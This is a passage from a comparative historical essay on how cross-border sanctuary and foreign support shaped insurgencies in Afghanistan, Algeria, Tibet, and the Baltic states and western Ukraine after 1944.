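It is harder to establish how much military help Pakistan gave along with sanctuary. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network acted as an arm of ISI. Afghan officials made similar accusations for years. Pakistan repeatedly denied giving the Taliban military aid, as an Associated Press report in Nový Čas (*Utajené stretnutie v Afganistane*) noted when the head of ISI visited Kabul in September 2021. Pakistan also arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's second-in-command, in Karachi in 2010. Some Afghan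 officials believed this was because he was talking to the Afghan government without Pakistan's permission. If they were right, Pakistan was using the kind of control over its guests that Guevara warned guerrillas about.

The evidence that Mullah Omar, the Taliban's founder, sheltered in Pakistan is doubtful. RAND and many American officials placed him in Quetta in late 2009. The Dutch journalist Bette Dam, who spent years researching his life, later concluded that he had hidden in the Afghan province of Zabul until his death in 2013 and had handed daily command to others. If she is right, the sanctuary in Pakistan served the men running the war rather than Omar himself.

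Whatever Pakistan gave the Taliban was much less than the mujahideen had received. No superpower funded them, and they never had a regular supply of modern anti-aircraft missiles. They taxed opium and trade, raised money in the Gulf, and could buy or capture rifles and explosives in a country that had been at war for decades. A safe place in Pakistan to live, recruit and plan was probably worth more to them than weapons.

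American forces could do little about the sanctuary in Pakistan. They carried out hundreds of drone strikes in the tribal areas, but the strike on Mansour was the first in Balochistan. The United States also couldn't easily punish Pakistan, because it relied on Pakistani ports and roads to supply its troops in Afghanistan. Pakistan closed those roads for seven months after an American air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011.

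### From Doha to the fall of Kabul

In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The Americans promised to remove all foreign troops and contractors within fourteen months. The Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan territory to threaten the United States, and to begin talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government was not a party, although the agreement called for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. Joe Biden, who succeeded Donald Trump as president in January 2021, postponed the withdrawal by a few months but went ahead with it.

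Kabul fell on August 15, 2021, after what VOA describes as an eleven-day offensive against an army that had 300,000 members, at least on paper. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan security forces since 2002, according to *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), a report by SIGAR, the special inspector general's office that Congress created in 2008 to oversee Afghan reconstruction. SIGAR concluded that the most important single cause of the collapse was two presidents' decision to withdraw American troops and contractors while the Afghan forces still could not sustain themselves.

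Contractors mattered because the United States had built an Afghan army that worked like its own. Afghan units depended on aircraft to bring supplies and reinforcements and to evacuate the wounded, and foreign contractors maintained the aircraft. When the contractors left, remote units ran out of ammunition, food and water, according to SOF News' *SIGAR Report*. American air strikes had already fallen by more than three-quarters between 2019 and 2020.

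Morale failed along with the supplies. Many Afghan soldiers took the Doha agreement as a sign that Washington was handing the country to the Taliban. The Taliban offered local commanders the chance to surrender, and each deal made the next garrison less willing to fight, which SIGAR, quoted in Task & Purpose, described as a domino effect. NorCal Public Media's *Why Afghanistan's forces fell immediately after the U.S. left* reports that President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle dismissed an early warning that the Americans were really leaving. Washington Examiner's *Afghanistan's government fell because of these six blunders, watchdog says* lists Ghani's handling of the army's leadership among the six short-term causes of the collapse that SIGAR identified.

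SIGAR's job was to examine American spending and the Afghan forces it paid for, so it was likely to find the main causes in Washington and Kabul. Its findings may still be right, but a study of why the Afghan forces collapsed can't establish why the Taliban had survived to benefit.

### How much the sanctuary explains

The Afghan government's dependence on American support best explains why it collapsed so quickly. Najibullah also faced insurgents based in Pakistan, but he survived for three years after Soviet troops left because fuel, weapons and money kept coming and his army could use them without Soviet soldiers. Ghani still had American money in August 2021, but his army could no longer maintain the equipment it had paid for. The sanctuary was much the same in both cases, so it can't explain why Najibullah's government lasted three years and Ghani's fell before the withdrawal was complete.

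American domestic politics explains the timing of the withdrawal. The war killed fewer than 25 Americans in each year from 2015 to 2020, so no sudden military pressure forced the United States out. Trump had campaigned against long foreign wars, and Biden had argued for a smaller commitment since he was vice-president. But both wanted to leave because two decades of fighting had not beaten the Taliban, and the sanctuary in Pakistan was one reason for that failure.

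Local grievances partly explain where the Taliban gained ground. Of the first six provincial capitals to fall in August 2021, five were in the north, well away from the Pakistani border and from the Taliban's original strongholds in the Pashtun south. The Taliban had spent years recruiting Uzbeks and Tajiks there who resented the government or the militias that fought for it. Bases in Quetta could not have produced this support on their own. But grievances were also widespread in many places where no insurgency grew this large.

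The best argument that the sanctuary mattered is that it kept the Taliban alive. It protected the leadership after the defeat of 2001, gave the movement time to recover by 2006, and remained available when the United States had about 100,000 soldiers in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. In Fearon and Laitin's model, the American withdrawal was the kind of shock that lets rebels win. Without refuge in Pakistan, the Taliban might have been too weak by 2021 to take advantage of the withdrawal, though one war isn't enough evidence to prove this.

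RAND found that insurgents with lasting state support win more often than they lose, and both Afghan wars fit that pattern. But the insurgents in both wars fought in the same country, sheltered in Pakistan and had some of the same commanders, so the two wars are not independent evidence for it.

### Fighting the Taliban without a sanctuary

Afghans have also fought the Taliban since 2021, in some of the same mountains but with little or no state support, so a rough check is possible. After Kabul fell, forces loyal to Ahmad Massoud, the son of the commander whom Hekmatyar's men had fought, tried to hold the Panjshir Valley north of the city, but the Taliban defeated them in less than a month. His National Resistance Front then turned to guerrilla attacks. The Afghanistan Freedom Front, under the former army chief Yasin Zia, joined the fight in 2022.

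Nobody has a reliable count of their fighters, and their own claims are a poor guide to their strength. A National Resistance Front official claimed more than 2,000 operations since 2021, while the group had announced only a little over 300 on social media, as *Resistance to Taliban Rule Persists in Afghanistan*, which grumpycombatveteran reposted from the Long War Journal, points out. The United Nations publishes both the attacks that opposition groups claim and the number it can verify:

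| Period | Claimed | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 41 | 19 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 36 | 14 |
| 1 February–13 April 2026 | 18 | 16 |
| May–July 2026 | 88 | 55 |

The first two rows come from Amu TV's *UN report says security incidents in Afghanistan up 15%* and KabulNow's *UN Report Warns of Rising Violence, Rights Violations, and Growing Restrictions* (2026), the third from the United Nations' *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2026), and the last from Ariana News' *UN warns of mounting humanitarian and human rights pressures in Afghanistan* (2026). The rows total 104 verified attacks in almost a year, mostly shootings, ambushes and grenade attacks on checkpoints and convoys. The true number is probably higher, because the UN has limited access and the groups have reasons to hide some operations. In its May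 2026 report, the UN judged that the groups posed no significant challenge to Taliban control.

Anti-Taliban groups have held almost no ground. On July 17, 2026, about 25 men from a new group, the Homeland Soldiers Front, seized a district centre in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan and left after several hours. *Anti-Taliban resistance groups increase attacks in northeast Afghanistan, district center briefly falls*, another article that grumpycombatveteran reposted, reports that this was the first district centre the Taliban had lost since 2021. A week later, the Afghanistan Freedom Front attacked in Zebak, in the same province, and said that it had captured and kept several outposts. According to the UN's information, the Taliban repelled the attack. War on the Rocks reports that no group had lasting control of a district by autumn.

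The Taliban were fighting NATO in the fields outside Kandahar at the same point after their own defeat. The counts of attacks are not directly comparable, but the difference in scale is too large to be explained by how attacks were counted.

Throughout the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, the elder Massoud and his allies in the Northern Alliance held part of the north-east. They had arms and money from Iran and Russia and a supply line through Tajikistan. Their successors, who are also fighting the Taliban, have no such backing and hold no territory. Outside support is not the only difference, however. Massoud's army was already in place when the Taliban took Kabul, and the Taliban are better armed today, partly with American equipment they captured in 2021.

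Pakistan may now be changing sides, which complicates the latest figures. It accuses the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacks Pakistan. Heavy fighting between the two governments broke out in February 2026. The Taliban's spokesman said the attackers in Badakhshan had come from Pakistan with Pakistani soldiers. Pakistan and the opposition groups deny any such help, and ABP Live's *Pakistan-Afghanistan Tensions* quotes analysts who disagree about it. Zalmay Khalilzad, a former American envoy, repeated reports that Pakistan was arming Afghans but gave no evidence, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges Afghanistan to act against militants and denies recruiting Afghan fighters*.

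This evidence is weaker than the evidence that Pakistan sheltered the Taliban. Still, the number of verified attacks more than tripled after the fighting between the two governments began, and some of the heaviest clashes were close to the Pakistani border. At least four new groups also started operations in 2026, which could account for much of the increase without foreign help. The figures up to January 2026, about five or six verified attacks a month, are therefore a safer guide to what the opposition could do on its own.

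The opposition has other problems besides the lack of a host country. It consists of more than a dozen groups with no common command. Many of its fighters trained for conventional war in the old Afghan army, and a former Afghan ambassador told The American Conservative that they lack experience as guerrillas (*In Afghanistan, Armed Resistance Threatens Taliban Rule*). He added that the Taliban get local intelligence through the mosques, which foreign troops could never do. Many Afghans dislike Taliban rule but are tired of war. Any of these problems could have kept the opposition small even if Pakistan had opened its border in 2021.

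The Taliban are also not a foreign occupier. Their soldiers are Afghans who know the country and its languages, and no voters abroad can decide that the war has gone on too long. They don't depend on a foreign army whose departure could bring them down, and they have no other country to go home to. Insurgents without a sanctuary could therefore fail against the Taliban even if they might eventually have worn down the Soviet Union or the United States.

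## Algeria and Tibet: when the border closes or the sponsor leaves

Pakistan's border stayed open during both occupations of Afghanistan, so neither war shows what happens when insurgents lose the use of a neighbouring country partway through. The FLN in Algeria and the Tibetan resistance both suffered that loss. France fenced off Algeria's borders in 1957, and by 1960 more than half of the FLN's soldiers were stuck outside the country, but Algeria still became independent in 1962. The Tibetans had a base in Nepal and money from the United States until they lost both in the early 1970s, and China still governs Tibet.

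### Algeria before the fence

The FLN began its war in November 1954 with about 300 men, armed mostly with hunting rifles, shotguns and homemade bombs. According to RAND, most of Algeria's 8.4 million Muslims ignored its call to revolt. French reprisals did much to change their minds. In August 1955 the FLN massacred 123 people near Philippeville. The French response killed 1,273 people at first and, by RAND's figures, more than 12,000 as the violence went on. By 1956 the FLN was raising taxes and running its own local committees as an alternative to the French administration.

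The FLN gained a sanctuary only in 1956. Tunisia and Morocco became independent of France that March and let the FLN's military wing, the National Liberation Army (ALN), set up bases where it trained and equipped men before sending them into Algeria. Egypt and Syria supplied weapons and training, and other Arab states gave money. *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, by the historian Frédéric Médard, reports that by the summer of 1956 the ALN had units of more than a hundred well-armed men. The bases seem to have helped the FLN move from small raids to larger operations, as O'Neill expected a sanctuary to do, but they didn't start the revolt, which had already spread through much of northern Algeria by then.

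### The Morice Line

France could hardly reoccupy Morocco and Tunisia, which it had just left, so it tried to close the borders from the Algerian side. The army first put up a fence facing Morocco. In June 1957 it began a stronger one facing Tunisia, named after the defence minister, André Morice, and finished it by the end of the year. The Tunisian line was about 450 kilometres long and the Moroccan one about 700, according to Jadaliyya's *Photographing Confinement*. On the Tunisian side, two electric fences ran on either side of a railway line, with minefields around them and searchlights above.

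A patient man with insulated cutters could still get through the fences. Médard explains that they served mainly as an alarm. When someone cut the wire, staff at a control post could tell from the change in current roughly where the break was. Artillery could shell the spot within minutes, while patrols drove along the fence to find the gap. If a group had already crossed, helicopters brought paratroopers to hunt it down before it reached the mountains. The French had 75 helicopters in Algeria in June 1956 and 257 two years later.

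RAND puts the number of soldiers patrolling the Tunisian line at 40,000, or about ninety per kilometre. The Soviet troops on border duty in Afghanistan would have numbered only about twenty per kilometre, even if all of them had been on the Pakistani frontier. France had easier ground to watch, since the southern end of the line ran into open desert. Its navy also searched ships for weapons.

The supply of arms soon dropped. *1958 A new Republic at war*, a history on the French defence ministry's Chemins de mémoire website, estimates that about 1,000 weapons a month crossed the Tunisian border in May 1957 and only 100 a month by early 1958. Médard adds that in 1957 the ALN lost more weapons than it captured and imported combined.

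The FLN's leaders feared that their units inside Algeria would die out, so in early 1958 they sent large groups to break through the line. From late January to late May, the ALN lost 4,000 men and 4,500 weapons, and about 1,000 French soldiers died. The last big battle, near Souk-Ahras, involved more than 1,000 ALN fighters and destroyed a French parachute company. After that, the ALN gave up mass crossings.

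RAND reports that the line killed 85 per cent of those who tried to cross it. That figure is probably too high, because the French could not count the men who slipped through without setting off an alarm. Still, the FLN stopped trying to cross, which is good evidence that the line worked.

### The war inside Algeria

With the borders almost closed, the French army turned on the ALN units left inside Algeria. General Maurice Challe, who took command in December 1958, gathered his mobile troops and sent them against one ALN stronghold after another, starting in the west and moving east. If the guerrillas re-established themselves, he sent the troops back. Small units called hunting commandos followed the guerrillas and lived in the hills as they did. Challe also tripled the number of Muslims serving on the French side, to 210,000.

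Médard puts the ALN's losses between February 1959 and March 1960 at 33,800 dead and 14,100 taken prisoner, with about 22,000 fighters left. He also estimates that the ALN had only about 46,000 fighters in mid-1958. If all these numbers are right, it must have recruited about 24,000 men in under two years, while under attack and cut off from its bases. More likely, the French counted some dead civilians as fighters, but even then the ALN must have found many new recruits.

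The fence was only one cause of the decline. French intelligence persuaded Amirouche, the ALN commander in the mountains of Kabylia, that double agents had infiltrated his ranks. He began a purge that spread to other regions and lasted into 1961. Estimates of how many of its own men the ALN killed in the purges range from 7,000 to 15,000. The French army also moved about 2.3 million villagers into camps, which made it harder for guerrillas to get food and information. By 1960 the ALN had no prospect of driving France out by force.

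### What the stranded army was still good for

The army outside Algeria kept growing. Chemins de mémoire puts it at about 10,000 men in 1958, and by 1960, according to Médard, around 30,000 were waiting in Tunisia and Morocco for a diplomatic victory. They did little fighting, but France had to keep tens of thousands of soldiers at the border fences in case they tried to cross again. France also couldn't destroy them without attacking Tunisia or Morocco.

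On February 8, 1958, after ALN raids from Tunisian soil, French aircraft bombed the Tunisian border village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, hitting a market and a school and killing about 70 people. Tunisia took the matter to the United Nations, and France had to accept American and British mediators. This angered French settlers and officers in Algeria, who already suspected Paris of wanting to give in. In May, when a politician who favoured talks with the FLN was about to become prime minister, settlers and soldiers in Algiers rebelled, and some officers threatened to march on Paris. French politicians turned to General Charles de Gaulle, who took office on June 1 and replaced the constitution that autumn.

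The bombing was one of the causes of this crisis. It came at the height of the fighting on the frontier, when the French army was winning, and it harmed France more than the ALN's attacks on the line did.

The FLN also used its freedom abroad to set up a government. In October 1956 France forced down an aircraft carrying Ahmed Ben Bella and four other leaders, and it held them until the end of the war. The leaders who remained free announced a provisional government in September 1958, based first in Cairo and then in Tunis. RAND reports that 39 states recognised it. Its first head, Ferhat Abbas, was a well-known moderate who made a good impression overseas. When France wanted to negotiate, this government could meet its representatives and claim to speak for the whole movement, which guerrilla commanders hiding in Kabylia could not easily have done.

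The FLN also had an international audience, and it timed its bombing campaign in Algiers to coincide with the opening of the UN General Assembly in 1956. French paratroopers broke the bombers' network in 1957, but their use of torture became a scandal in France and abroad. American and British support declined, and French diplomats had to defend the war at the UN year after year. In December 1960 the General Assembly recognised Algeria's right to self-determination.

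De Gaulle first offered Algerians a choice about their future in September 1959, while Challe's offensive was succeeding, so battlefield defeat can't explain the offer. According to RAND, he made it because he had come to see the war as a danger to France's economy and political stability. France had lengthened military service to nearly 28 months, and 1.5 million of its soldiers eventually fought in Algeria. In January 1960 settlers put up barricades in Algiers and fired on the security forces. French voters approved self-determination in a referendum in January 1961, and four generals attempted a coup that April. Each revolt gave voters another reason to want the war over.

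The FLN could hold out in the talks because delay hurt France more than it hurt the exiles in Tunis. It refused an amnesty, rejected anything short of independence, and insisted on keeping the Sahara, where France had found oil. The March 1962 agreement met nearly all of its demands. That summer the FLN's army on the borders finally crossed into Algeria. Its commander, Houari Boumédiène, used it to defeat rivals within the FLN and put Ben Bella in power.

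The ALN sometimes fought its hosts. Médard counts 2,000 of its men who died in fighting with Moroccan and Tunisian forces, the kind of trouble Guevara warned guerrillas about. But neither government expelled the FLN, and both wanted it to win.

France might have left Algeria even without the sanctuary. RAND notes the argument that no strategy at that time could have held a colony indefinitely against a determined national movement. The FLN also had strong support inside the country. In December 1960, three years after the paratroopers had cleared the city, crowds of Muslims marched through Algiers with FLN flags. The sanctuary probably affected the date and the terms more than the final result. Without it, France might have found a weaker negotiating partner and settled for a form of Algerian autonomy that let France keep the oil.

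### Tibet: a revolt that began without a sanctuary

Chinese troops invaded Tibet in 1950 and reached Lhasa, the capital, the following year. At first they left the Dalai Lama's government in place there but imposed communist reforms on the eastern regions. In 1956 they besieged and bombed the monastery of Lithang in Kham, an eastern region, and local tribesmen took to the hills. RAND repeats estimates that 80,000 Tibetans were fighting by 1957 and that 40,000 Chinese soldiers died in eastern Tibet between 1956 and 1958. Neither figure is reliable, because few outsiders could enter the region to check. But the revolt was clearly large, and it had no foreign base and almost no foreign help.

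American aid began in 1957, when the CIA trained six men from Kham on the Pacific island of Saipan. Two of them parachuted into central Tibet that September with a radio, according to Man's World's *A Cold War in Shangri la* (2000), which draws on interviews with former fighters and CIA officers. The first arms drop, in late summer 1958, consisted mostly of old British rifles, so that nobody could trace them to the United States. By then a trader named Gompo Tashi had brought thousands of fighters together in southern Tibet.

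In March 1959 the people of Lhasa revolted, fearing that the Chinese meant to kidnap the Dalai Lama, and he escaped to India. Chinese troops crushed the revolt and then defeated Gompo Tashi's forces in the south. The CIA responded by expanding its programme, but the strongest part of the resistance had already lost. It moved its training to Camp Hale, an old army base in the mountains of Colorado, where about 260 Tibetans trained before it closed in 1964.

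From September 1959 to January 1960 the CIA dropped four groups of these men into Tibet. The first landed north of Lhasa and found that the Chinese had already destroyed the force it was supposed to join. Another 34 men went to two huge encampments north and north-east of the city, where aircraft delivered rifles, mortars and machine guns. The fighters there had brought their families and herds. The CIA told them by radio to split up, but they stayed together. Chinese aircraft found them on the open plain and bombed them for days, killing thousands of men, women and children. Five of the 34 parachutists reached India. The last group, of seven men, landed in the east. One survived and spent twenty years in a Chinese prison.

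The lack of a nearby sanctuary probably contributed to this disaster. The mujahideen could leave their families in Pakistan, but these Tibetans were hundreds of kilometres from a safe border, so their families had to travel with them, which made them slow and easy to see.

The airdrops then stopped. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Washington became much more reluctant to send aircraft over communist countries. The CIA did not fly over Tibet again for almost a year, according to its in-house history, *Covert Action in High Altitudes*.

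### The base in Mustang

Gompo Tashi and the Dalai Lama's brother, Gyalo Thondup, chose a new base in Mustang, a dry and remote part of Nepal that juts into Tibet. The plan was for groups of 300 men to pass through it and set up their own bases inside Tibet. The CIA had discussed a few hundred men, but word spread among the refugees and more than 2,000 came. When the press noticed, the agency held back its support. During the first winter, the men boiled their shoes and saddlebags for food, and several froze to death.

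In early 1961 an airdrop armed about 800 of the fighters, and they began to raid the highway between Xinjiang and Tibet. In one ambush they killed a senior Chinese officer and captured a bag of documents. The documents gave the United States its first hard evidence that the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, had failed. According to Man's World, the raids continued until 1964 and made the road almost unusable, so China built a detour farther from the border.

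That was the most the guerrillas achieved from Mustang, and officials in Washington disagreed about whether it mattered. In 1962 George Ball, the acting secretary of state, feared that the raids were only a pinprick. Averell Harriman, who oversaw East Asia at the State Department, replied that the raids supported the Dalai Lama's claim to offer an alternative to Chinese rule. Both views could be right. Moving a road inconvenienced China but did not loosen its control over any town or district.

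The planned bases inside Tibet never came about because, according to the CIA's history, the plains were bare and had too few people to hide a guerrilla force. RAND also notes that the Chinese punished any help to the resistance with death. By 1968, no radio teams remained in Tibet, according to a CIA report that the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum for the 303 Committee*. China was then going through the Cultural Revolution, but the resistance could not take advantage of the serious disorder in Tibet.

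By then, the force in Mustang was living in fifteen camps, under orders to avoid any offensive action that might lead China to retaliate. The Center for Asian American Media (CAAM) says raids continued throughout the 1960s, but agrees that the CIA came to discourage them because it mainly wanted intelligence. In 1968, a CIA official summed up the programme's achievements inside Tibet as "minimal".

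The sanctuary in Mustang therefore sustained about three years of regular raids along one stretch of the border, and perhaps some scattered ones afterwards. The heaviest fighting was between 1956 and early 1960, before any fighters were in Mustang. Outside support mostly prolonged the existence of an armed force in Nepal, although RAND argues that it prolonged the conflict substantially. RAND's two studies date the war to 1956–1974 and 1959–1974. If the war ended with the regular raids in 1964, it lasted eight or five years instead of eighteen or fifteen. With either start date, the median length of the wars against occupiers would fall from 13 years to 12.

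### A sponsor that wanted harassment

The United States never promised to free Tibet. In 1951 its ambassador in India offered the Dalai Lama money if he went into exile, "so long as mutually satisfactory purposes are being served". Sam Halpern, a senior CIA officer at the time, later told Man's World that the idea was to keep the Chinese annoyed and occupied. He said that nobody wanted a war over Tibet and that the programme took little money and no American soldiers.

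The interpreter for the men at Camp Hale recalled that they believed they were training for independence, and that a signed picture of President Eisenhower in the games room made them think he supported it.

The budget was consistent with Halpern's account. In January 1964 the CIA requested $1,735,000 for a year of all its Tibetan work, according to *Memorandum for the Special Group*, published by the Office of the Historian. Half a million of this was for 2,100 guerrillas in Nepal, or about $240 a man, and another $180,000 was for the Dalai Lama. The programme's stated purpose was to keep the idea of an autonomous Tibet alive and to build a capacity to resist if events in China created an opening. American spending on the mujahideen in 1987 was about a hundred times the total Tibetan request, after adjusting for inflation.

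A sponsor with such limited aims can hold back its guerrillas whenever they become inconvenient. In June 1964 European reporters filmed the Tibetans ambushing a Chinese convoy, and the CIA suspended its support for six months because the film threatened to expose its role. Yet in 1962 John McCone, the agency's director, had asked his colleagues why the United States created such forces if it couldn't ultimately control how anyone used them.

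India also recruited Tibetans for its own purposes. After losing a border war with China in 1962, it set up the Special Frontier Force, a commando unit planned to have 10,000 Tibetans under Indian officers. The CIA helped train the force, but India used it only to guard the Indian border, so some of the resistance's best potential recruits never fought for Tibet.

American aid ended gradually. According to CAAM, the CIA told the resistance leaders in 1969 that it would phase out its support over three years. The agency's history shows that officials were still willing to pay for a smaller force in September 1969. Minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Questions Pertaining to Tibet, 1969–1972* show that in March 1971 a White House committee under Henry Kissinger approved a cut from 1,800 men to 300. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing four months later.

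Washington's opening to Beijing gave officials a strong reason to end their support for the Tibetan guerrillas, a programme that already had few defenders. President Nixon and his advisers agreed that the operation's main effect on China would be to hamper better relations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They also judged the guerrillas generally ineffective, and the raids had largely stopped years earlier.

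In 1972 the United States set aside money to resettle the remaining fighters, many of whom did not want to go. Nepal, which had tolerated them for more than a decade, was under pressure from China and wanted them out. In 1974 its army moved in to close the camps. The Dalai Lama sent a recorded message asking the men to give up their weapons, and most obeyed. Their commander, Gyato Wangdu, had been one of the first six trainees on Saipan. He tried to reach India with a small group, but Nepali soldiers killed him near the border.

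### Why one movement won and the other did not

The Algerian revolt drew on a much larger population, relative to the occupier's, than the Tibetan one did. France had about five people for every Algerian Muslim, while China's 1953 census counted roughly 2.8 million Tibetans among more than 580 million people, or about one in 200. This difference affected politics as well as recruitment. If Algeria had stayed part of France on fair terms, its Muslims would have become a large bloc of French voters with a claim to French living standards, whereas China could absorb Tibet without changing how it governed anyone else.

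Neither occupier wanted to leave at first. France had treated Algeria as part of its own territory since 1848, and nearly a million settlers lived there. French leaders changed their minds because the war required conscription, brought down the constitution and led to two revolts by French officers. De Gaulle could make his government safer by giving up Algeria. China's leaders faced no voters, free press or rebellious generals over Tibet, and they saw it as a border region that a hostile power might use against them. American support for the guerrillas can only have strengthened that belief.

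This difference also decided how much diplomacy could achieve. In 1959, 1961 and 1965, the UN General Assembly passed resolutions criticising China's conduct in Tibet. But the Beijing government did not hold China's UN seat until 1971, and it had no alliance with the countries criticising it. France, by contrast, belonged to the UN, depended on American goodwill and cared about its reputation in the Arab world.

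Tunisia let the FLN run a government and an army from its territory, while India gave the Dalai Lama asylum but wanted him to confine himself to religion. In 1959 he asked the United States to recognise his government, but it offered only to support his case at the UN. The FLN's backers wanted Algeria to be independent, whereas the United States, Tibet's main sponsor, had not decided whether it favoured independence or autonomy.

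Sanctuary lost most of its military value in both wars long before they ended. The Morice Line shows that an occupier with enough troops and suitable ground can cut insurgents off from a host that still supports them, though few occupiers could spare 40,000 soldiers to guard a fence. In Mustang, the border was open, but this is of little use if guerrillas can't survive on the other side or their sponsor tells them not to cross. Two wars are too few to establish how common either problem is.

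The political value of a refuge abroad lasted longer than its military value, because it didn't depend on getting men across the border. The Algerian leadership in Tunis was able to wait until France tired of the war. The Tibetan leadership in India has also survived. According to the CIA's history, the covert programme seemed not to have been worthwhile if judged by the Tibetans' prospects in the 1970s, but it had helped to keep them together as a political community. They have had much less to bargain with than the Algerians did. In 1988 the Dalai Lama publicly offered to accept autonomy within China instead of independence, and his envoys held talks with Beijing from 2002 to 2010 without reaching an agreement.

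## The Baltic states and western Ukraine after 1944: resistance with no state behind it

The partisans who fought Soviet rule in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and western Ukraine after 1944 had almost no foreign support, unlike the Tibetans in Mustang, whom the United States backed until it lost interest. The Soviet Union and its allies controlled the land around them, and the nearest neutral country, Sweden, lay across the Baltic Sea. The partisans still fought an organised war for about nine years, which makes it one of the clearest tests of what insurgents can do alone against an occupier.

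After signing a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, the Soviet Union seized western Ukraine from Poland that year and annexed the Baltic states in 1940. Soviet authorities carried out mass deportations until the German invasion of June 1941 drove them out. When the Red Army returned in 1944, many people expected the deportations to resume.

### Fighters, weapons and hiding places

The largest force was the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), the armed wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN). *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Yuri Zhukov, 2007) cites German intelligence estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 fighters in May 1944. Later historians usually estimate 25,000 to 40,000 at any one time. By autumn 1944 the UPA could move freely across about a quarter of Ukraine, where more than ten million people lived, and the OUN was collecting taxes and providing some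 medical care there.

Lithuania had perhaps 30,000 partisans at the peak in 1945. Some 12,000 or 13,000 people took part in Latvia over the whole war, and about 10,000 in Estonia. Juodis's *Sovietų saugumas prieš ukrainiečių ir lietuvių partizanus 1944–1953 metais* compares the Ukrainian and Lithuanian wars and finds that Soviet forces used similar methods in both, but that the fighting in Ukraine covered a larger area and was fiercer, especially at first.

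Most of the partisans' weapons were left over from the world war. Retreating armies had abandoned rifles, machine guns and ammunition, so the partisans could start fighting without a supplier, but nobody replaced the ammunition they used. Many partisans had served in units that the Germans raised. Farr (2018), reviewing a history of the Soviet campaign, notes that guerrillas and their leaders had often collaborated with the Nazis. Ukrainian nationalists also killed large numbers of Polish civilians. Zhukov estimates up to 40,000, and other estimates are considerably higher.

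The UPA's internal refuges were the Carpathian mountains and the marshes and forests farther north. The Baltic partisans also began in the forests, but large camps were easy to find. By the winter of 1946–47, according to *Cold War Lithuania* (Reklaitis 2007), which draws on Soviet archives, they were living in groups of no more than five, hiding their guns during the day and working on their supporters' farms. At night, ten or fifteen would gather for an attack and then scatter again. Others hid in underground bunkers and also got their food from the farms.

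Resistance required a great deal of trust. Roger Petersen, who studied Lithuanian villages in *Resistance and Rebellion* (2001), argued that close-knit communities could sustain a rebellion because neighbours knew whom to rely on and looked down on anyone who refused to help.

Few partisans thought they could defeat the Soviet Union alone. They hoped to wear it out, or to hold on until Britain and the United States went to war with it. The Lithuanian leader Juozas Lukša wrote in 1947 that his comrades had trusted the Atlantic Charter, the Allied statement of aims from 1941, and had never considered that the Allies might stop fighting before restoring the freedoms it set out. When President Truman promised that year to support nations resisting communism, a partisan newspaper announced that preparations for war had reached their final stage.

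Neither Britain nor the United States was planning such a war. In Fearon and Laitin's model, the partisans were holding out for a shock that would almost certainly never come. Their contacts abroad also gave them conflicting advice. Émigré envoys told the Lithuanians in autumn 1945 to keep attacking, while another envoy urged them in 1946 to save their strength for the expected war.

### The heaviest losses came first

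The Center for Research on the Liberation Movement's *Stalin's "Fight Against Banditry." Round One* (2021) dates the UPA's first clashes with Soviet forces to the second half of January 1944. In February the UPA ambushed a leading Soviet general, Nikolai Vatutin, who died of his wounds, and Moscow began a full-scale campaign. The UPA lost heavily in open battle, so its leaders told their units to retreat into the forests until the front had moved west.

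Regular soldiers were poor at finding the insurgents. In July 1946, according to Zhukov, 75 per cent of 3,753 Soviet operations in western Ukraine produced no result. The NKVD, the interior ministry's security force, was more effective because it started with the villages. Its troops would surround a village, impose a curfew, and spend several days searching it and interrogating residents. They then posted guards on the roads and forest trails to cut off supplies, and used what they had learned to search the surrounding woods.

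Civilians suffered heavily. Soviet records for 1944 to 1946 list 476,360 "bandits and others" in western Ukraine, of whom 23 per cent died, 53 per cent went into detention and 24 per cent gave themselves up. The total is almost five times the highest estimate of the UPA's strength, so most of these people can't have been serving guerrillas. Zhukov (2013), in *Population Resettlement in War*, cites evidence that up to three-quarters of the 107,792 people the NKVD killed or captured in 1944 were unarmed.

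The same figures imply about 110,000 deaths by the end of 1946. Zhukov's total for the whole war, from 1943 to 1955, is 127,454. If both counts cover the same kinds of people, more than 85 per cent of the deaths came in the first three years of Soviet reoccupation. Lithuanian losses followed a similar pattern. The figures below are rounded from Soviet records and probably include some people who weren't fighters.

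| Year | Lithuanian partisans killed | Events in the four territories |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 2,500 | The Red Army returns and the UPA reaches its greatest strength |
| 1945 | 9,700 | Lithuanian numbers peak, and thousands of men accept amnesties |
| 1946 | 2,100 | The UPA's large units have broken up; Soviet forces kill the Latvian leader Pēteris Supe |
| 1947 | 1,500 | Soviet authorities deport more than 26,000 families from western Ukraine |
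| 1948 | 1,100 | They deport almost 40,000 people from Lithuania in May |
| 1949 | 1,200 | They deport more than 90,000 people from the Baltic states in March; Lithuanian partisans form a joint command |
| 1950 | 600 | Soviet forces kill the UPA's commander, Roman Shukhevych, in March; in July the OUN orders the remaining units to disband |
| 1951 | 600 | Soviet forces kill Lukša |
| 1952 | 500 | A few hundred partisans remain in Lithuania |
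| 1953 | 200 | Soviet forces capture Jonas Žemaitis, the head of the Lithuanian joint command, in May |

Lithuania had perhaps 4,000 partisans left in 1946 and about 2,000 in 1948. Estonia's main partisan organisation, the Armed Resistance League, collapsed in 1949. In Ukraine, Shukhevych's successor, Vasyl Kuk, kept an underground network running until his capture in 1954. The *Journal of Soviet and Post-Soviet Politics and Society* also dates the end of underground fighting there to the mid-1950s, about ten years after the large units broke up.

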